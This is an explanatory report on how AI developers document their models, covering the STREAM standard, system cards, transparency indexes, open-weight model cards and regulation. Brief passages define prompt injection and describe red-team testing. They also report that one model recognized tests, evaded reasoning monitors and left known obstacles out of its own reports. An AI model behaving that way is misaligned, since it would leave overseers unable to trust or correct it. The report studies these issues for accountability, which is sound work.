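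STREAM also calls for reporting which safeguards were active, a detail that has no field of its own in NIST's documentation template. Testing a version without safeguards avoids refusals, but such versions sometimes score lower than the protected ones, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both.

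If a model grades the answers, the developer should identify it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Automated graders can recognize answers from their own model family and give them higher marks.

All the information has to be in one document. NIST's template lets a field refer to another source. Under STREAM, however, a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. By the same rule, Anthropic would get no credit for reasoning published only in its separate risk report. The rule is strict, but it spares readers from assembling the evidence themselves.

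STREAM rates only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test clearly enough for others to notice the flaws. The scoring also gives every criterion the same weight, although omitting the safeguards is usually worse than omitting a forecast. As with any overall transparency score, a reader should therefore check which criteria a report missed.

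The first version doesn't fully cover studies of uplift. NIST is taking comments on its own draft about those until February 22, 2027.

### How three reports from 2025 did

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the researchers rated the reporting independently, then all three settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but were not neutral about its value.

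The paper gives the number of criteria as 28 in one place and 23 in another. The full checklist has 28, but some are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others only if a model does. Three apply only if there is a human baseline, and two others only if there is none. At most 23 can therefore apply to a single test, which is evidently the total Reed and colleagues use in their summary. Even fewer apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader.

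Eight of those 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partially met. No report met the remaining seven. Among other things, the reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and specific conditions that would have disproved the developer's conclusions.

Reporting on individual tests was worse than this combined record. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The most met for any one test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Each developer could have improved its reporting by copying the others. For SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

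The same virology test shows how much the answer format can matter. On the version OpenAI used, which had one correct choice per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model must find all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the two models.

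SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole change. The example still shows why a report should mention any departure from the usual method. OpenAI did this well for another test, on laboratory protocols, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

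Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This makes the results look much more serious. However, Gemini took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini.

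In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states what score it would consider notable on each of its automated biology tests.

### Reasons to keep test questions secret

Developers have two good reasons to withhold test questions. A detailed question about a dangerous pathogen, together with a correct answer, could help someone use the pathogen as a weapon. Publishing a question also risks contaminating the training data of later models.

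A reader can learn very little from a secret test. Anthropic's report for Opus 4 described a test of 33 private questions on biological weapons but gave only a brief description of their subject, so Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps. With only 33 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% would also extend about 14 points either way.

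Reed and colleagues propose publishing one example question, which would leave the other 32 uncontaminated. The developer should say whether the example is typical, since an unusually easy one would make the test look easier than it is. If the example is dangerous, the developer can black out the pathogen's name and the technical steps but leave enough to show what kind of answer the test requires. Evaluators can also keep a whole test set private and publish only the scores. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun a program of this kind, which tests models on blind data.

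If details are too sensitive to publish even in this form, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. STREAM then gives the developer credit for the withheld information. A statement that the institute received the questions confirms only that they exist. Readers would learn more if the institute also said whether the questions fit the threat, whether the answer key was sound and whether it agreed with the developer's reading of the score.

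## How does documentation compare across the leading developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of their safety tests but reveal very little about their training data. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, is much more open about how it builds its models. Several organizations have scored the developers, and their results can differ widely. In two comparisons from around the same time, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, got 14 points out of 100 in one and about 80% in the other.

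### Two system cards from the same week

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later, the same day as the model. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, lists the OpenAI document at 28,000 words, about two hours of reading.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
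|---|---|---|
| Length | About 28,000 words | More than 200 pages |
| Training data | One sentence | One paragraph |
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, AI research |
| Outside testers | AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | METR, Frontier Design Group |
| Safeguards during tests | Off for the main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, on for the tests about teenagers | Off for some tests, which used a "helpful-only" version |
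| Safeguards in the product | Classifiers, monitoring for misaligned behavior | Classifiers, with exemptions for vetted users |

In its section on data, OpenAI writes only that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic at least lists the kinds of sources it used.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate risk on different scales. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of its three areas. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's framework has no matching level for cybersecurity, so readers can't tell from the ratings which company's model poses the greater hacking risk.

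Test scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in its new ones, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and datasets. Scores from different companies' cards are presumably even less comparable.

An outside body can avoid this problem by testing every developer's models in the same way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) charts scores on its virology test. Four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, scored between about 59% and 62%, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and far above the experts' 21.6%. SecureBio left out questions that a model refused to answer, so the scores measure the models' knowledge, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

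OpenAI's card follows some of the advice on uncertainty in NIST's draft on benchmarks. It includes 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and OpenAI notes that one apparent decline, on hateful requests with images, is not statistically significant. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the results are some evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would handle new attacks.

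OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection are less convincing. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material such as a web page to redirect an AI agent. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to test it. The model resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, but it may do worse against an attacker it hasn't trained with. The further tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, a company that builds its own attack tools, are therefore more useful than a slightly higher internal score.

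### What changed in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The assessment of dangerous capabilities, which began on page 71 of the GPT-6 Astra card, comes near the front of the new one. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites pages 7 to 22 for the biology results alone. The new order helps readers who care most about catastrophic risks, but anyone comparing the two cards has to search for the matching sections.

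In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses several unfavorable findings that OpenAI put in the summary. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also rated it High for AI self-improvement, the first time it has given a publicly released model that rating. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting this "rather than dodging", though he doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

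A list of outside testers shows little of what they achieved. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and sent its first findings four days later. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks companies run on DNA orders. With the separate biology filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

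The versions with full product safeguards had always refused these requests, so the public was probably never at much risk from this flaw. But anyone who got past the filters would have met little resistance from the first version. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release, which would have left little time to fix any problems SecureBio found at the end.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

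A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about such models. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. Each indicator has a definition and an example of a satisfactory answer. For one indicator, for instance, companies are asked to name their five main sources for each way they acquire training data.

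The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. The companies fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about evaluations, but usually without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

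The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the indicators changed. Wan and colleagues revised them for 2025 and added new ones on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and none of the three did well.

Another reason is that points were easier to earn in the 2024 edition. Every company submitted a report that year and could earn points for information first published in that report. On average, companies disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators. In 2025, Anthropic, xAI and four other companies submitted no report, so the researchers had to find the information themselves, with some help from AI agents.

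Some of the fall in scores does reflect less disclosure, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The losses would also probably be more even if the new indicators were the only cause. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral may have lost points partly because it sent no report, but Meta sent one and its score still halved. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the best scores in 2023 and the worst in 2025.

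Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into it. That effort has some value to readers because the reports are public, but a low score may reflect a refusal to prepare one as well as secrecy.

Wan and colleagues point out that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received middling scores. They suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses. A plausible explanation is that business customers can ask for details before they sign a contract, which users of free chatbots can't do.

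### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies themselves, using their documents as only part of the evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, before either of the September cards came out. It used public material, including model cards, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

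Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, which together had 37 indicators. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall result and its results in the two areas most closely related to documentation. The second column gives each company's group in the 2025 transparency index.

| Company | Transparency group, 2025 | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
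|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Middle | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Middle | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Middle | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba | Middle | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | Bottom | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | Middle | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Bottom | F (0.33) | F | D- |

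Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI ranked first in this area because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers, but its lead was narrow, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. The institute criticizes xAI for having no data on whether its models can do AI research and no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework, so readers couldn't tell from their documents whether a test result had crossed the company's own threshold.

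The grade for information sharing is an imperfect guide to documentation. Some of its ten indicators are clearly relevant, such as whether a company reports serious incidents and publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Others cover whether the company answered the institute's survey, supported safety regulation and endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company with excellent documents could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

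The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven experts disagreed. Small differences in the averages shouldn't count for much. If a single expert had graded OpenAI two letters lower throughout, its average would have dropped by about 0.29 points, enough to put it behind Google DeepMind. The gap between these companies and Mistral is much too large to be the result of one expert's grades.

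### Cheaper and narrower comparisons

*AI Transparency Atlas* describes an automated method for scoring documentation. A program searches the web for each item on a checklist of what documentation should contain, then passes the results to three language models, which vote on whether the information is detailed, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total, while the transparency index took a team of researchers a year.

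According to the *AI Transparency Atlas*, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% for their documentation, and most other providers scored below 60%. The worst gap was in documenting tests for deceptive behavior, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points. They also lost 124 of 200 points on made-up facts and 116 of 200 on child safety.

The method can mark a developer down for omitting information that it has published, because the search may miss a document. The language models also score only how much a developer writes about a topic, so a detailed description of a bad test could get full marks, as it could under STREAM.

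The same paper includes a more traditional reading of five cards from 2025, which shows how much the emphasis varied.

| Card | Main emphasis |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attacks, information with both harmless and harmful uses |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, compressed versions of the model, further training, safeguards |
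| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Safety tests, including attacks by several outside organizations |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 | Agents, alignment, study of the network's internals, model welfare |

Meta's emphasis makes sense for a model that anyone can download, because its users have to run it on their own hardware and add their own safeguards. The differences among the other developers' cards are harder to explain by the type of model, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell fairly similar products. Google's card was the most useful on energy use, and OpenAI's was the most useful on outside attacks.

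Free Systems covers 28 models from nine developers, including recent ones such as Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Visitors can compare two models side by side to look for gaps in what the developers report. The site makes it easier to consult documents that few people would read in full. But 16 of the 28 cards are for models by OpenAI or Anthropic, and the most prominent figure on the card for GPT-6 Astra, a capability rating of 99, describes the model, not the quality of its documentation.

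These comparisons cover little of what happens once people use a model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses on that. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organizations share information on usage, effects on society, incidents and user feedback. For each practice, it rates the progress of the leaders and of everyone else, but it doesn't rank the organizations.

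The leaders have made "significant" progress in sharing usage information. The other organizations' progress is rated "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so that rating is of little use. The more important finding is that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. A system card published on release day can't fill this gap because the harm hasn't happened yet. Developers would have to update the card or publish regular reports.

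### Why the rankings disagree

The comparisons give very different weight to the same subjects. In the transparency index, 20 of the 100 indicators concern training data and another nine concern computing power and its environmental effects, so a company that reveals nothing about either can score at most 71. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, training data counts for 15% of the score and hardware, software and energy for 5%, so the same company could reach 80%. The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for the contents of training data, so a company that doesn't disclose them loses no points.

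These weights explain only a small part of the difference between xAI's two scores. A company could score 71 in the index without any points for data and computing, but xAI scored 14. A bigger reason is probably that the index awards points for specific facts, many of them about the company's policies and the effects of its products, whereas the Atlas gives credit for treating a topic in detail. The Atlas also covers Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, after Wan and colleagues had finished scoring.

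DeepSeek's rating depends on whether an assessment covers company policy. It is in the same group as Anthropic in the transparency index, but it fails the Future of Life Institute's assessment, in which Anthropic comes first. The institute looks for a safety framework, a governance structure and a way for staff to report concerns. DeepSeek has published little on any of these, but most of the transparency index covers other topics.

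Choosing a comparison by subject therefore makes more sense than averaging the comparisons. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books should look at the index's indicators on data. A government worried about biological weapons would learn more from the grades for risk assessment, and even more from a STREAM score for the relevant test. A hospital that wants to summarize patient records would still have to do its own validation of a model.

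### Late and missing cards

Developers sometimes publish a model's documentation after its release, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do.

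Google's reason is weak, because an experimental label doesn't protect the people who are already using a model. If anything, they need to know more about its faults. OpenAI's reason is better for catastrophic risks. If a company has tested a more capable model and found the danger acceptable, a weaker one is unlikely to add much. But the argument doesn't cover ordinary faults. A programmer who builds a product on GPT-4.1 needs to know how often that model hallucinates, and a different model's card doesn't provide that information.

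The argument also fails when the model without a card is the stronger one. In March 2026, OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's Pro versions usually spend more computation on each answer, so tests of the standard version may understate what the Pro version can do. Readers could easily miss the gap, because a search for the GPT-5.4 system card turns up the Thinking card.

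OpenAI has since shown that a developer can publish a card before most people get the model, as Google could have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on June 26, when the company gave the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced it on July 9. The first users had documentation from the start, and OpenAI could still add later results.

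A card published on time can still be incomplete. The change log for GPT-6 Astra's card has six entries from the first four weeks. OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly, and expanded its account of what the alignment tests can't show. It also added an appendix covering two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to write separate cards for them, but a customer looking for Luna's documentation has to know that it is in Astra's card.

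### Whether a longer card is a better one

In early July 2026, commentators counted 319 pages in Anthropic's card for Fable, 77 in OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and 26 in Google's for Gemini 3. The GPT-5.6 figure must refer to the preview card, since the full card wasn't out yet.

The order matches the Future of Life Institute's overall grades, which rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third among the three. A company that runs more tests has more to write about, but the grades are much closer together than the page counts. All three companies got a C+ for risk assessment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B- for information sharing, although one company's card was about three times as long as the other's.

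Page counts also depend on choices unrelated to openness. Large charts and sample conversations take up a lot of space. A company can also move material into a separate document, as Anthropic does with most of its argument about misalignment, which shortens the card without telling the public any less. And a long card can devote its length to the wrong topics. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, for instance, gives far more space to model welfare than to training data.

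Very short cards have little room for details about tests. Up to 23 of STREAM's criteria can apply to a single test, so a developer that reports ten tests of dangerous capabilities may need to supply as many as 230 details, which would be hard to fit into 26 pages along with everything else.

Important findings are easy to overlook in long cards. Mowshowitz writes that much of the GPT-6.2 card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks as one would expect, and he skips those parts. OpenAI's numbered summary at the front helps, especially since it includes bad news. But OpenAI chooses what goes into it, and few readers will check the rest of the card for what was left out.

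## How well are open-weight models documented, and do users act on it?

Nearly all of the most downloaded open-weight models have a card, but many cards leave out limitations and safety tests. When somebody modifies a model and republishes it, the new version tends to have a shorter card, and anything copied from the original card may no longer be true. Users download models with fuller cards more often, but there is little evidence that they heed the warnings or the license terms.

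### A text file that anyone can write

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, where *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million models at the end of February 2026. Anyone can add a model, and nobody reviews the text of its model card before it appears. The card is a text file called README.md in the model's folder. It can start with optional structured tags for details such as the model's license, its training datasets and the model it is based on.

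Other people then change the model and publish the result. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, or compress it to run on a smaller computer. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced which models were made from which others among 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. IBM can't add a filter to copies on other people's computers, so the model card is one of its few ways to warn the people who use them.

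### What the cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models with the most downloads on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had some kind of card and 425 (85.0%) stated a license. Safety terms appeared in 376 (75.2%), but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

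The safety figure is probably too high, because the search keywords included "capabilities", "interact" and "environment". A card would count if it advertised the model's capabilities or explained how to set up a programming environment. The same search found 256 cards with terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but the keywords for those dangers also included "capabilities". Even with such broad terms, about a quarter of the models had no match.

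Chae and colleagues counted a use policy only if a model's card or license mentioned it. This rule excluded Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Including it would raise the share of models with a use policy to about 40%. The rule is reasonable, since someone who reads only the card would not learn of the policy. Such a policy may also be hard to enforce. Most of the 500 models have permissive licenses, which allow almost any use, and Chae and colleagues argue that these licenses often override a separate list of banned uses.

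The most popular models are not typical of Hugging Face as a whole. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of all models on the site had a card, and that half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

Cards were rarer in October 2022, when 32,111 of 74,970 models (about 43%) had one, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section.

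| Section | All cards, 2022 | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, not how well it worked or where it failed. The 2022 and 2026 figures can't show whether documentation has improved, because the researchers searched for different things.

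Manual review can find more gaps in model cards than a keyword search. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read the cards of 500 popular models for sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, and found that 96% contained nothing about bias, risks and limitations. These are small, single-purpose models, so the figure doesn't carry over to large chatbots, but the original model card was designed for this kind of model.

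*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with what ethicists and policymakers ask for, using 43 requirements drawn mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Between them, the five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the requirements, and the five from trending models covered 11. The cards were best on intended uses, training and test results. They contained almost nothing on fairness, and none explained how a user could interpret the model's predictions.

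Ten cards are a small sample, and since half came from a list of good examples, ordinary cards may be worse. But the 43 requirements are also demanding. The model card format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed covers only 20 of them, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still miss more than half. Some requirements, such as explaining how people can overrule the model's decisions, also depend on the finished product.

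### Whether users act on a card

Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards affect downloads by writing cards for 42 popular models that had none or only a few lines. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes on each card and uploaded them in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models with little or no documentation as a control.

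In the second batch, of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%. The control group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the control group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control group too. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the increase.

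Downloads are an indirect measure of whether users act on a model card. A card can raise downloads by making a model easier to find or by including code that people can copy. If a hospital decided against an unsuitable model after reading its card, downloads would be lower even though the card had been useful.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 66,909 models. The most popular 10% had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and software than the least popular 80%. This doesn't show that the cards caused the popularity, since a well-known laboratory may write better cards and attract more users anyway.

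Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related terms in its card. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, and the developer's identity mattered much more. The two results are compatible, because Chae and colleagues looked only at very popular models and counted words about risk, not code examples. Users may well value instructions more than warnings.

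Users also don't seem to choose mainly by performance. When Kadasi and colleagues tested the sentiment models on standard datasets, the correlation between popularity and performance was at most 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer a weaker model, such as easier installation. Comparing the scores in the cards would not have helped users much, because about 88% of the developers had overstated their models' performance.

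The evidence on license terms is clearer. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, developers had dropped restrictive conditions and released the application under a permissive license. People also drop restrictions when they modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of fine-tuned models had a different license from their parent model, usually a less restrictive one. For example, Google's Gemma license bans some uses and requires developers to pass its terms on, but the licenses that most often replaced it do neither.

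These figures don't show whether developers never read the terms or read and ignored them. Model publishers are also partly to blame. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 4.2% of 4,077 models with a permissive label included the full license text, compared with 91.9% of applications. Such licenses require application developers to pass on the text, but those who want to do so usually won't find it with the model.

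### When the model changes and the card doesn't

Suppose a company downloads a chat model whose card accurately reports that it refuses nearly all harmful requests. The company fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions and answers, then republishes it with the original safety section unchanged. That section may now be badly wrong, even though the new training data contained nothing harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. One of Meta's Llama models complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after a short round of training on general instructions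 and answers. Training on math problems or medical exam questions left its rate at about 1%.

The type of data is therefore a useful but unreliable clue to how training will affect refusals. Math problems left refusals largely intact in seven of the eight models and weakened them considerably in the other. Repeating the same training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, shifted the result by up to 26 points. Developers can't work out the new refusal rate from the old card and a description of the training, so they have to test the model again.

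A small test of 20 harmful requests would catch the worst cases. If a modified model complies with 34% of harmful requests, and each request is independent, the chance that it complies with none of the 20 is 0.66²⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. At a 12% compliance rate, the chance is about 8%, so a developer would need more requests to be confident of catching the problem.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that could refer to the original model's card but not copy it. Developers would rerun the safety tests after significant changes and state which parts of the old card still apply. This would be a lot of work for hobbyists, but the proposed minimum is a spot check of the most important scenarios.

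Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of modified models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card isn't necessarily worse than a long, outdated one if it directs readers to the parent model. Hugging Face has a tag for naming the parent, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that the tag is voluntary and that no mechanism checks it. The card's text is an unreliable substitute. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that searched the text for model names found the right parent in only 54.3% of 2,055 cases.

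Failing to document a model's parent matters for security too. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, prompts designed to attack a model work better on its descendants than on unrelated models. Users who don't know where their model came from can't tell whether a newly discovered attack affects them.

### Product cards, structured tags and automatic drafts

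*Blueprints of Trust*, from the software company Red Hat, proposes a "Hazard-Aware System Card" for companies that build products on models. The card lists the product's components, its known hazards, the safeguard against each one, and the flaws fixed in each release. Each hazard gets a number, similar to those that security researchers give software bugs.

In the paper's invented example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company notices a rise in complaints and records the problem as ASH-2025-0142. It tightens a filter, changes the chatbot's standing instructions and publishes an updated card that lists both changes.

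This would keep a card current for a company that monitors its own product, but it would do less for someone who uploads a fine-tuned model and never learns how others use it. Companies would also have to assign their own hazard numbers until a central body took over, which *Blueprints of Trust* concedes could cause overlaps and confusion. The proposal includes no trial with companies or customers.

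To save work, the software that assembles the product would also produce the card, in a machine-readable format. A company could then automatically block a release if, for example, a hazard had no recorded safeguard, though such a check would not detect false entries.

Hugging Face lets developers declare a model's training datasets in its tags, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that only 7.1% of models have this information. NIST's draft template has fields for a model's version and lineage, but these would help only if developers filled them in. A platform could require developers to name a parent model or explicitly enter "none" before publishing.

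Language models could do some of the writing. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,541 research papers about AI models and datasets. Language models drafted cards from the papers, and the researchers compared each draft with a reference card based on the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. Other language models graded a sample of the drafts from 1 to 5.

The best system, a Qwen model, averaged 4.55 for its model cards and 4.51 for accuracy alone, but it left out about 21% of the fields in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 and filled in only about 22% of the fields, so a well-written card can still be mostly empty. On average, the systems did well on basic model details but completed fewer than half of the ethics and maintenance fields. Adding the code and the Hugging Face page to the best system's input made almost no difference.

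The scores call for some caution because language models also wrote and edited the reference cards. Two human experts gave a sample of these cards an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5. The winning Qwen model had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage. The systems tested were mostly small models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

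Zhang and colleagues recommend treating the results as drafts for people to review. Even a perfect writer could only summarize existing information, so it could not report a refusal rate that nobody has measured. Many fine-tuned models also have no paper to summarize.

Automation is more promising where a program can take the measurement itself. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental impact sections in 2022 came from training tools that track carbon emissions and write the section automatically. A fine-tuning tool could do the same for safety by testing the model on a set of harmful requests before and after training and adding both refusal rates to the new card.

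## What do laws require developers to document?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a short report with each new model, including a summary of how dangerous they judged it to be. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union requires more detailed documentation of many more models, but most of it goes to regulators and business customers. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

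### California's two levels of duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training and any later training by the same developer. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model is therefore covered only if their own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

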